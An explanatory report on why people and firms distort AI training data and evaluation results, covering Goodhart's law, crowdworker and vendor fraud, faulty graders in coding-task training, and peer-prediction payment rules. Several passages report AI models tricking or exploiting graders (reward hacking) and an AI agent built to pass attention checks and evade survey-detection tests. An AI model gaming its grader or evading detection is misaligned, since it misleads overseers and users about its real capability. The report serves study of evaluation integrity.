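# Strategic and adversarial incentives in AI data collection and evaluation

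## Why would anyone distort AI training data or test results?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People and firms supply the examples, a developer trains the model on them, and an evaluator tests the result so that others can decide whether to buy it, fund its maker or regulate it. Hardly anyone in this chain can check the others' work directly. The developer usually doesn't see how the data was labelled, and the buyer sees a test score but not the ability it is meant to measure. Some people will therefore make data look better than it is, or inflate a score, when that takes less money or effort than improving the data or the model.

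### How a model gets its training and its score

Training a language model usually starts with a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Post-training then shapes how the model answers questions and performs tasks. People write sample answers, pick the better of two model answers, or set problems that a program can mark, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever earned approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, which gives whoever supplies the data for it more to gain or lose.

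Testing relies on splitting the data in two. Developers do what they like with the training set, and their models are ranked on the test set, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt explains in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, for years the most quoted benchmark, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark score or by users' votes.

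The answers to those 14,042 questions are already known, so the score matters only as evidence of the model's latent capability. This is the general ability that the test is supposed to reveal and that the evaluator cannot observe directly.

### What each participant sees and gains

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, drew a map of the parties who produce and use test results, as groundwork for a simulation of the whole evaluation market. With data suppliers added at the front, it looks roughly like this:

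| Participant | Can see | Cannot see | Stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Their own effort and sources | How closely the developer will check the work | Pay, and sometimes influence over the model |
| Developers | Training data, internal tests, user data, rivals' public scores | How much care went into the data they bought | Sales, investment, lighter regulation |
| Evaluators | Their questions and the model's answers | Often, what the developer trained the model on | Fees, reputation, wide use of their test |
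| Deployers and buyers | Published scores, news coverage, their own experience | The model's abilities before they commit to it | A product that works, or one they can sell on |
| Regulators | Leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports | Capabilities and user satisfaction | Decisions that hold up |
| Funders | Scores, market adoption, press, incidents | Capabilities | Returns from backing a winner |

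News media amplify some of these signals more than others. Dave and colleagues describe AI capability as a "credence good", the economists' term for a product whose quality the buyer has trouble judging even after using it (car repair is the textbook case). They also describe a loop in which capital flows to high scorers, which makes a high score worth more and gives developers more reason to pursue one. Evaluators may take money from the developers they test, which can give them a stake in the results.

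Betting on test results can give people a financial reason to distort them. Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, lists one on which company's model will top the coding average on LiveBench, a public leaderboard, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, traders in late August were bidding close to sixty cents for the Anthropic contract, based on a two-point lead. Corrections made to the leaderboard after the deadline do not count, so traders can be paid for a wrong score if it has not been corrected by then.

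Benchmark scores also have legal weight. Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class, which brings extra duties, if it has high-impact capabilities, and lists benchmarks among the tools for assessing them. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such capabilities, so a modest score does not guarantee that it avoids the class. Recital 111 says these benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risk, but a benchmark can stop being a strong predictor once something depends on it.

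### Goodhart's law and the principal-agent problem

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities.

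Steele (1999) stresses in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that a statistical regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, exam marks may track knowledge very well among pupils whose teachers ignore the exam. If the school then ties teachers' pay to the marks, the earlier correlation describes conditions that no longer exist.

Economists usually analyse financial incentives to distort data or results as a principal-agent problem. A principal wants something done, and the agent who does it knows more about the work and has their own aims. The principal can pay only for what they can observe. An AI company is the principal when it buys data, and an agent when it sells a model to a customer who has seen the model's leaderboard ranking.

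*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when an agent has several duties and the principal can measure only some of them. Its running example is the American debate over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and essay writing in favour of the basic skills on the standardized test. Both effects can occur at once, because incentive pay changes how hard people work and what they work on.

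### Ten units of effort

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between improving a model's coding, which a benchmark tests, and improving how clearly it explains its work, which no benchmark tests. Each ability equals the square root of the effort devoted to it, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. The model's usefulness to the customer is the sum of the two abilities.

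At first, the developer earns one unit of money for each unit of either ability. Once buyers start reading the leaderboard, each unit of coding ability also earns a bonus.

| Bonus for coding | Effort on coding / explaining | Coding score | Explaining ability | Total usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 / 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 / 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

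The developer shifts effort between coding and explaining until a little more effort would earn the same on either one. With a bonus of 1, coding earns twice as much as explaining, and because of the square root the effort divides four to one. With a bonus of 2, coding earns three times as much and the effort divides nine to one. Compared with no bonus, the score is then 34 per cent higher and usefulness is 11 per cent lower. The improvement in coding is real, and a customer who wanted only coding would be better off.

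The result in this example depends heavily on the fixed total. If the bonus also made the developer work harder, customers could benefit. At a nine-to-one split, any total effort above 12.5 units leaves them better off than the original ten did. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this. In their model, the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger when working on it makes the unmeasured task easier, and weaker when the two compete for the same hours. For competing tasks, they use the example of a home builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot. They prove that if the job is worthless without care, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee, the best contract has no bonus. Removing the bonus is mostly not an option in AI, because customers and investors, rather than the benchmark's publishers, reward high scores, and evaluators cannot stop them.

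Several recent papers apply this model to AI. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) treat the AI model as the agent, with a fixed amount of effort to divide among more qualities than its training signal covers. They prove that total value falls below the best possible whenever the signal influences behaviour at all, even if it correctly weights every quality it covers. The proof does not establish the size of the loss, which could be trivial or enormous.

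*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) also treats the laboratory as the agent and derives how much each test item should count. A single item should have weight *w* · *x* / (*x* + *rs*), where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how readily effort improves it, *s* is the variance of the noise in its score and *r* is the laboratory's dislike of risk. The item should count for nearly *w* if effort reliably improves its score, but only half of *w* if *rs* is as large as *x*. Most benchmarks instead weight all their items equally.

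There is also some evidence from people. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) studies contests on Kaggle, a site where contestants compete to build the best-scoring machine-learning model. It uses a language model to read contestants' code and measure how much effort went into creative work, which the contest's sponsor wants, and how much went into mechanical work, which mainly raises the visible score and which AI tools have made easy. It finds that contestants put too much effort into the mechanical work.

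### Why competition makes it hard to stop

Now suppose there are two developers, and buyers take whichever model scores higher on coding. Each developer can choose the even split or the 8/2 split. If both split evenly, they tie and share the market. Either one can then take the whole market by moving to 8/2, so the other has to follow or sell nothing. Once both have moved, they tie again, and customers are worse off than they were under the even split.

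This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. It can arise even if neither developer is dishonest or likes the outcome. A test or payment scheme is strategyproof if honesty is each participant's best choice, whatever the others do. Buyers in this example have no such test or scheme, since a developer that put its effort where customers wanted it would lose every sale.

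The ranking in this market is still correct, since two equal developers tie before and after, and only the number has changed. Hardt reports a similar pattern from image recognition, though the causes there may be different. Researchers competed on the ImageNet benchmark for nearly a decade, and the order of the models still carried over to other datasets, while the accuracy figures did not. Strathern's wording is therefore a bit too strong, since a measure under pressure can still rank correctly after its values become unreliable. Hardt doubts that this holds for language models. They train on huge web crawls, and outsiders don't know how much test-like material each model's data contained, so a worse model may score higher because it trained on more of that material.

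### Four causes of a misleading score

An inflated score looks the same on a leaderboard whatever produced it. Four quite different things can.

Deliberate deception means knowingly passing off a false result as true. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography pupils answers to the statewide test to raise her own performance rating. Officials caught her in 1989. A data worker who guesses at labels but bills for careful judgement is doing much the same.

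Some optimisation for the test breaks no rules. Examples are the teacher who drops essay writing to drill the tested skills and the developer at 9/1. Developers may also train a model on a benchmark's question format without using its questions, which can raise the model's score more than its ability.

Selective reporting misleads through the choice of which results to publish, even though every published number is true. Suppose chance moves each test result up or down independently, with a standard deviation of two points. A developer who tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best result will, on average, report a score about three points above their true score.

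Honest error and noise can distort test results without any strategic intent. If ten developers have equally good models and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top score on the leaderboard will be about three points too high on average, even if nobody hides anything. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this the regressional form of the law, in which picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones, and no choice of imperfect measure avoids it. They distinguish it from the adversarial form, where an agent with different goals causes the damage. Repeated runs would show how large the noise is, but they are far from standard. In a 2025 review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which no more than ten ran multiple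 evaluations or reported statistical significance.

Test material can also contain errors. The same review describes a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive images showed the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20 per cent.

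Such a model would work equally badly on a hospital's untreated patients whether its developer had planned the trick or never noticed it. A score is valid if it supports the conclusion that people draw from it, regardless of what the developer intended. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, likewise spoils the score whether an engineer put them there or a web crawler collected them.

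Intent matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. A fine may deter someone from lying about results, but it won't make a small test set more reliable. Repeating the test reduces noise but doesn't remove the advantage of having stolen the answers. Noise also doesn't change in response to being measured, whereas someone gaming the score will adapt to new rules.

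## Do people and firms paid for training data supply what was ordered?

The people who write and label training data have the first chance to game the data collection process. Many do the job properly, but on some platforms a large share of the work is careless, fraudulent or produced by a chatbot, and buyers often can't identify that work.

### Who does the work, and for what pay

For simple tasks, a developer or researcher can post small jobs on a crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific and pay everyone who completes one. Specialised work usually goes through data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which hire thousands of contractors and sell the data they produce. Scale AI recruited workers through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier, so the person typing an answer could be several steps away from the company that ordered it.

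凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, follows an out-of-work writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who took a job at Mercor. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked about her CV. She then signed a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

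Paying per item creates the clearest incentive to rush. Suppose a buyer pays $1 per label and a careful worker needs five minutes for each. The careful worker earns $12 an hour, which is also the rate Prolific recommends, according to *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Someone who guesses needs perhaps one minute per label, and so earns $60 an hour if the buyer checks nothing. With four possible answers, a quarter of the guesses are right, so the guesser would still earn $15 an hour from a buyer who checked every label and paid only for correct ones.

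The threat of expulsion can deter cheating by workers who expect months of further jobs. It does little to deter somebody who can open a second account or whose project may end next week. Chatbots have made the problem worse, because pasting the question into one is about as quick as guessing and the answer usually looks fine.

### How often workers hand the job to a chatbot

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, which estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers about what they had seen since. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience,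 so less experienced researchers may have missed some. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire.

Most other measurements come from opinion surveys and psychology studies, but these draw on the same platforms as AI work. Of those 100 researchers, 38 had used crowd workers to train machine-learning models and 58 had used them to evaluate model outputs.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3 per cent of people said they had used AI on open-ended questions. Westwood also built a program that completes whole surveys unaided. It answers as a person of a given age, income and education, keeps track of its earlier answers, and types letter by letter with plausible typos. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions meant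 to catch people who aren't reading. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program always typed 17.

That experiment showed that such a program can pass, but did not measure how many are in use. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five tests that detected agents and rarely flagged humans, then ran them on seven platforms.

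| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| Humans, in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk (through CloudResearch) | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not statistically distinguishable from that of the in-person participants. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that always escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and each survey paid $1. Buyers can rely on that gap to discourage such agents only as long as capable models stay expensive to run.

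A study funded by Prolific found even less, flagging under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies and around 16 per cent of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood, who had declined to take part, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders can't examine its detector. Still, MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, did much the worst in both studies.

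A third of people on Prolific admit to using AI, but few fail the tests. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) draw a useful distinction in *Reply to Westwood* that may help explain the gap, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Asking a chatbot for help with one answer is different from sending an agent to complete the survey, and an agent that keeps up an account for months with no human involved is harder still to run. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues concede that their tests may miss people who only get help, which is probably the more common problem for training data.

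Plenty of fraud involves no AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that an investigator, Litman, found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker identities for sale. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with little English, trying to earn money from surveys.

Bad work costs the buyer money even when the buyer catches it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared how well people and language models work out whether "they" means one person or several, had to discard the answers of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. It had paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

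A label from a chatbot may be better than the one the worker would have supplied. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with the original human coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the coders less. Buyers who only want correct labels might not mind the substitution, though they could have bought the labels directly from the model for much less. But if they want to learn what people think or how they write, a chatbot's answers aren't what they ordered.

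### Allegations and admissions at the vendors

The best-known case concerns Scale AI's work for Google. In 2025, *Inc.* magazine reported on internal documents about a programme called "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to employ specialists. Landymore summarises the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Former workers said that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, that many spammers got paid, and that some who were removed returned using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

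Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents are good evidence that Scale AI received spam. How much of it reached Google's models is unknown.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One admitted using AI and shared what looked like a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. So some contractors do use AI and Mercor acts on it, but the only evidence of how many is one contractor's impression that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

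Cox also quotes a contractor from other AI projects who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Choosing at random is shirking, but deliberately picking the worst answer is closer to data poisoning, which means manipulating training data to change how a model behaves. One rater among hundreds probably has little effect.

### Selling tasks that look like tests

Vendors increasingly sell tasks for AI models to practise on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The vendor supplies the task, the grader and the "environment", which is the software the model acts in, such as a code repository or an imitation of Airbnb's website.

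Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people in this trade for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. One firm estimated that training on a single task uses roughly $2,400 of computing, so a bad task wastes more than its price. Quality control is the main bottleneck, and one researcher asked how anyone could be sure that the contractors weren't "just using LLMs". Quality control may also get harder. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that as models improve, fewer experts can write test questions hard enough to challenge them, so the cost of each good question rises at an increasing rate. The same presumably holds for hard training tasks.

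A vendor has good commercial reasons to make its tasks resemble a famous benchmark, because such tasks fit software the customer already runs and any improvement shows up on a scale everyone recognises. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises "published gains on public benchmarks" and coding tasks that work "out of the box" with SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs. Turing's *Agentic Environments* offers a single environment for worked examples, training rewards and evaluation. Prime Intellect lists about 365,000 tasks as ready for both testing and training, in a library that includes the benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2 and BrowseComp.

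Surge AI also lets some laboratories train on a dataset first and pay only if it "moves the metrics that matter". A vendor on those terms can't make money from gibberish, but it has much the same incentive as a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. If the customer's metrics are public benchmarks, the surest way to get paid is to supply data that resembles the benchmark questions. Training on realistic bugs may well make a model better at fixing bugs, but the customer will find it hard to tell how much of the gain in its score comes from that improvement.

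### What a flawed grader teaches

Graders can reject correct work and accept wrong work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of software bugs in which hidden tests decide whether a model's fix earns a reward. Two families of AI models looked for faults in the tests, and the audit counted a fault only if running code reproduced it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55 per cent had a test that rejected a correct fix, often because it required something that was not in the bug report. In one task, adding a sentence to the description raised a small model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. On the tasks that survived the audit, about 26 per cent of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong.

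Training usually compares several attempts at the same task and moves the model towards the ones that scored higher. If a faulty test rejects every attempt, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If the test rejects only some of the correct attempts, training favours those that happened to match the unstated demand, and the model gets better at guessing the grader's quirks. If the test accepts wrong fixes, training reinforces whatever produced them.

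Buyers often screen tasks by how many attempts succeed, and discard those that no attempt solves. This removes many faulty tasks, since 74 per cent of the never-solved ones in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' sample rejected correct fixes. But the model was learning almost nothing from those tasks, and the harmful ones pass the screen because they are occasionally solved. Models trained on 512 audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on 512 unaudited tasks of similar difficulty, whereas the screen brought no such gain.

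The evidence on overly permissive graders is more mixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes and saw no detectable change in later scores. Yet *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half of the graders too permissive cut a model's true capability by 7 points. Both results can be right, because three quarters of the wrong fixes still earned rewards after the extra tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that such errors are systematic, since the same flaw rewards the same wrong code every time the model returns to the task.

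SWE-Gym is free, so its error rates may not apply to tasks that cost $2,000. But the leading laboratories also face the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees listed models tricking the grader among their top concerns, and Anthropic said in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

### Bad data from honest workers

Buyers cause some of the bad data. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, American data workers describe low wages, unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relayed similar complaints in 2023 from people who reviewed answers by Google's chatbot Bard, some for $14 an hour. Even an honest worker will cut corners when given three minutes for a five-minute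 job. Katya had just lost one project without warning when she accepted the next on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

Wrongly rejecting work also does harm. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment. The signs they relied on most were an AI-like style and unusual speed, but a person who writes fluently and quickly shows both. Wrongful rejection also gives other workers less reason to be careful rather than guess. If the buyer in the earlier example wrongly refuses a fifth of careful labels, careful work pays $9.60 an hour instead of $12.

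### Why the ordinary checks miss so much

The oldest check is to slip in questions whose answers the buyer already knows. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four such questions, chosen because earlier annotators had strongly agreed on the answers. These questions catch people who click at random, but they are easy by design, so buyers learn little from them about how carefully people answer hard questions, and a chatbot will usually get them right.

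AI-text detectors are unreliable, particularly when someone has reworded the output or mixed it with their own writing. Scale AI's supervisors were advised to use one. Under the instructions that Cox obtained from an OpenAI project, reviewers may not use detectors. They must judge the overall pattern and never explain their suspicions, because workers who know the signs can hide them. This secrecy makes sense, since the only agent that evaded Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests was designed by someone who knew the tests. It also leaves an innocent worker with no specific accusation to answer.

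Identity checks make it harder to run many accounts at once, and they probably explain some of Prolific's low failure rate. Traded accounts and VPNs make these checks less effective. Even a perfect check confirms only who is doing the work, and a verified expert can still paste answers from a chatbot.

Another check is redundancy, which means giving the same item to several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time. The majority is then right about 90 per cent of the time, and all three agree on about half the items. If all three instead paste the question into the same chatbot, which is also right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on every item and the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. Buyers commonly judge quality by agreement statistics, which measure how far workers agree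 beyond chance. In the chatbot case, the statistic would be perfect even though the majority answers are less accurate. Low agreement doesn't prove cheating, because honest people disagree more when a text is ambiguous. A bonus for matching the majority would reward the three workers who used the chatbot and penalise a careful worker who noticed something the others had missed.

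## How can a buyer pay for honest answers when nobody knows the right one?

For more than twenty years, economists and computer scientists have searched for payment rules that don't penalize a careful worker for disagreeing with the majority. They mostly had product reviews and student essays in mind, but the same rules can also be used to pay people who label data for AI.

### When the truth comes out later

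Suppose a buyer asks a programmer how likely it is that an AI model's bug fix will still work after a month, and the programmer privately thinks 70 per cent. A month later, the buyer records the outcome as 1 if the fix still works and 0 if it doesn't, and pays the programmer one dollar minus the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

| Stated probability | Pay if the fix works | Pay if it fails | Average pay, given a 70% belief |
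|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

If *q* is the programmer's real belief and *p* the stated one, average pay is 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)², so stating anything other than *q* lowers the programmer's average pay. Economists call a payment rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking rules lack it. If the buyer paid a dollar multiplied by the probability the programmer gave to the actual outcome, an honest programmer would average 58 cents and one who claimed certainty would average 70. Even under the proper rule, shading the answer by ten percentage points costs the programmer only one cent on average.

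### Why paying for agreement fails

Nobody can find out whether a chatbot's answer was really "helpful", so a buyer can compare a rater's judgement only with other people's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows what goes wrong if the buyer pays raters when their reports match. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and raters have a pleasant experience 85 per cent of the time with a good product and 45 per cent with a bad one. A rater who has had an unpleasant experience should still expect a 54 per cent chance that the next rater had a pleasant one, and so hides the bad experience to get paid.

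Raters can also do without the experience altogether. If everybody says "good" every time, they all match and nobody has to try the product.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' alternative, peer prediction, treats each rater's report as a forecast of another rater's. The buyer picks a second rater as a reference and uses the first rater's report to calculate the probability of each report the second could give. In the example, the reference rater has a 54 per cent chance of saying "good" if the first rater says "bad", and a 71 per cent chance if the first rater says "good". The buyer then uses a proper scoring rule to score that forecast against the reference rater's actual report.

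One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, a rater who had a bad experience expects −0.69 for admitting it and −0.75 for hiding it. The buyer can add a constant so that no payment is negative. The rater doesn't need to calculate anything, but has to trust the buyer's arithmetic and believe that the reference rater is honest. Under those conditions, the rater expects to earn the most by answering honestly, so honesty by everyone is a Nash equilibrium.

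Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If all raters always say "good", no single rater gains by answering differently, and each scores −0.34, which is higher than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest.

The problem gets worse when honest rating takes effort. Miller and colleagues mention that staff at the news site Slashdot noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments. Miller and colleagues propose multiplying all scores by a number large enough to make the work worthwhile, which preserves the incentive to be honest. In their example, when the others are honest, trying the product raises a rater's expected score by only 0.024 compared with saying "good" unseen. If a rater needs ten cents to make up for the effort of trying it, each point must be worth over four dollars. At that rate, raters who all agree to say "good" each earn about $1.20 more per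 product than they would by being honest, before counting the effort saved.

The buyer also has to know the 85 and 45 per cent figures in advance, or estimate them from old ratings.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the behavioural economist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that doesn't need those figures. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so an answer scores well when it is more common than raters predicted. A proper scoring rule separately rewards accurate predictions.

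This favours honesty because people who have had an experience tend to expect it to be more common than people who haven't had it do. The average prediction mixes the two groups, so each rater should expect the crowd to underestimate how common their own true answer is. With the product from the previous example and a very large crowd, a rater who had a bad experience expects to score about +0.15 for reporting it and −0.19 for saying "good".

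Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that the guarantee of Bayesian truth serum requires the number of raters per item to grow without limit, whereas a buyer of labels might pay for three. A later version works with small groups, but raters can earn its maximum reward by all giving the same answer without looking at the item.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the scheme by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so lying could be detected. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. That is encouraging, though labelling data takes effort, unlike recognising a brand. Lehmann (2024) reviews such schemes and finds that they need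 more empirical validation, which is hard to get because most are too complex to explain easily to participants.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Two raters who label every image clean will agree as often about different images as about the same one. Dasgupta and Ghosh use this to separate real agreement from empty agreement. Suppose one rater labels images A and B, and another labels B and C. Each earns a dollar if their labels for B match, and loses a dollar if the first rater's label for A matches the second's label for C. Neither knows which image they share.

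In an example with numbers from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), two careful raters agree that about 40 per cent of images are "clean" and about 30 per cent are "violent". They disagree about the rest, with each saying "clean" for half of those images, so each says "clean" about 55 per cent of the time.

| What the two raters do | Match on the same image | Match on different images | Average pay each |
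|---|---|---|---|
| Both look and report honestly | 70% | 50.5% | 19.5 cents |
| One looks, the other flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One looks, the other always says "clean" | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Both always say "clean" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Under simple payment for agreement, the colluders in the bottom row would have earned a dollar each and the honest pair 70 cents. With the payments shown here, if looking takes ten cents' worth of effort, an honest rater comes out 9.5 cents ahead and a lazy one gets nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, for yes-or-no questions, it is an equilibrium for everyone to work carefully and answer honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays more.

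Questions with more than two answers are harder. On a five-point scale, one grader's 2 makes another's 3 more likely, so graders can earn more by agreeing to call every 2 a 3. Shnayder and colleagues checked how often this matters, using 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The original rule was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five. They fix this by counting two different grades as a match if one makes the other more likely. With that change, no joint strategy beats honesty, and strategies that take no effort do strictly worse, although some dishonest strategies may tie with honesty.

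These results concern average pay, but a rater who dislikes risk, or who gets a bonus only above some threshold, may not be trying to maximise it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) therefore looks for rules under which honesty gives a rater the best chance of scoring above any given threshold. This requirement limits it to fairly simple scores.

### Cheap signals, shared chatbots and spot checks

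The proofs also assume that raters can learn only what the buyer wants to know about each item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, drop that assumption. A student grading an essay can see its length and spelling at a glance. If all the graders mark by length, their marks agree on each essay and vary between essays, just as careful graders' marks would. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule this out if it relies only on the raters' reports, without advance information about how careful answers are distributed. Such a scheme also can't identify a bias that honest raters share, such as a habit of mistaking longer answers for better ones.

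Their paper predates chatbots but describes the problem they cause well. Suppose both raters in the table paste every image into the same AI model, which always gives the same label to the same image and calls 55 per cent of them clean. Their labels match every time on the same image and 50.5 per cent of the time on different images, so each rater earns 49.5 cents for almost no work, two and a half times the honest pay.

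Gao and colleagues propose checking a few randomly chosen items against a trusted expert's labels. The buyer pays a flat fee for the unchecked items, and pays for the checked ones according to how well the rater's label matches the expert's. Care is worthwhile for the rater when the chance of a check times the extra pay that care earns on a checked item exceeds the cost of the effort. Suppose the buyer applies the subtraction rule to the expert's labels, with ten dollars at stake instead of one, and the expert agrees with a careful rater as often as another careful rater would. Care then adds $1.95 on a checked item, so checking just over 5 per cent of items justifies ten cents of effort. If the rater could get $1.50 of that by using a chatbot, care would add only 45 cents, and the buyer would have to check about 22 per cent.

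Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction does not reduce the number of expert checks needed under any suitable scheme they knew of. If a rater is compared only with an expert, the incentive just has to cover the rater's effort. Under peer prediction, when the other raters are all making no effort, it must also make up for the reward the rater loses by not agreeing with them.

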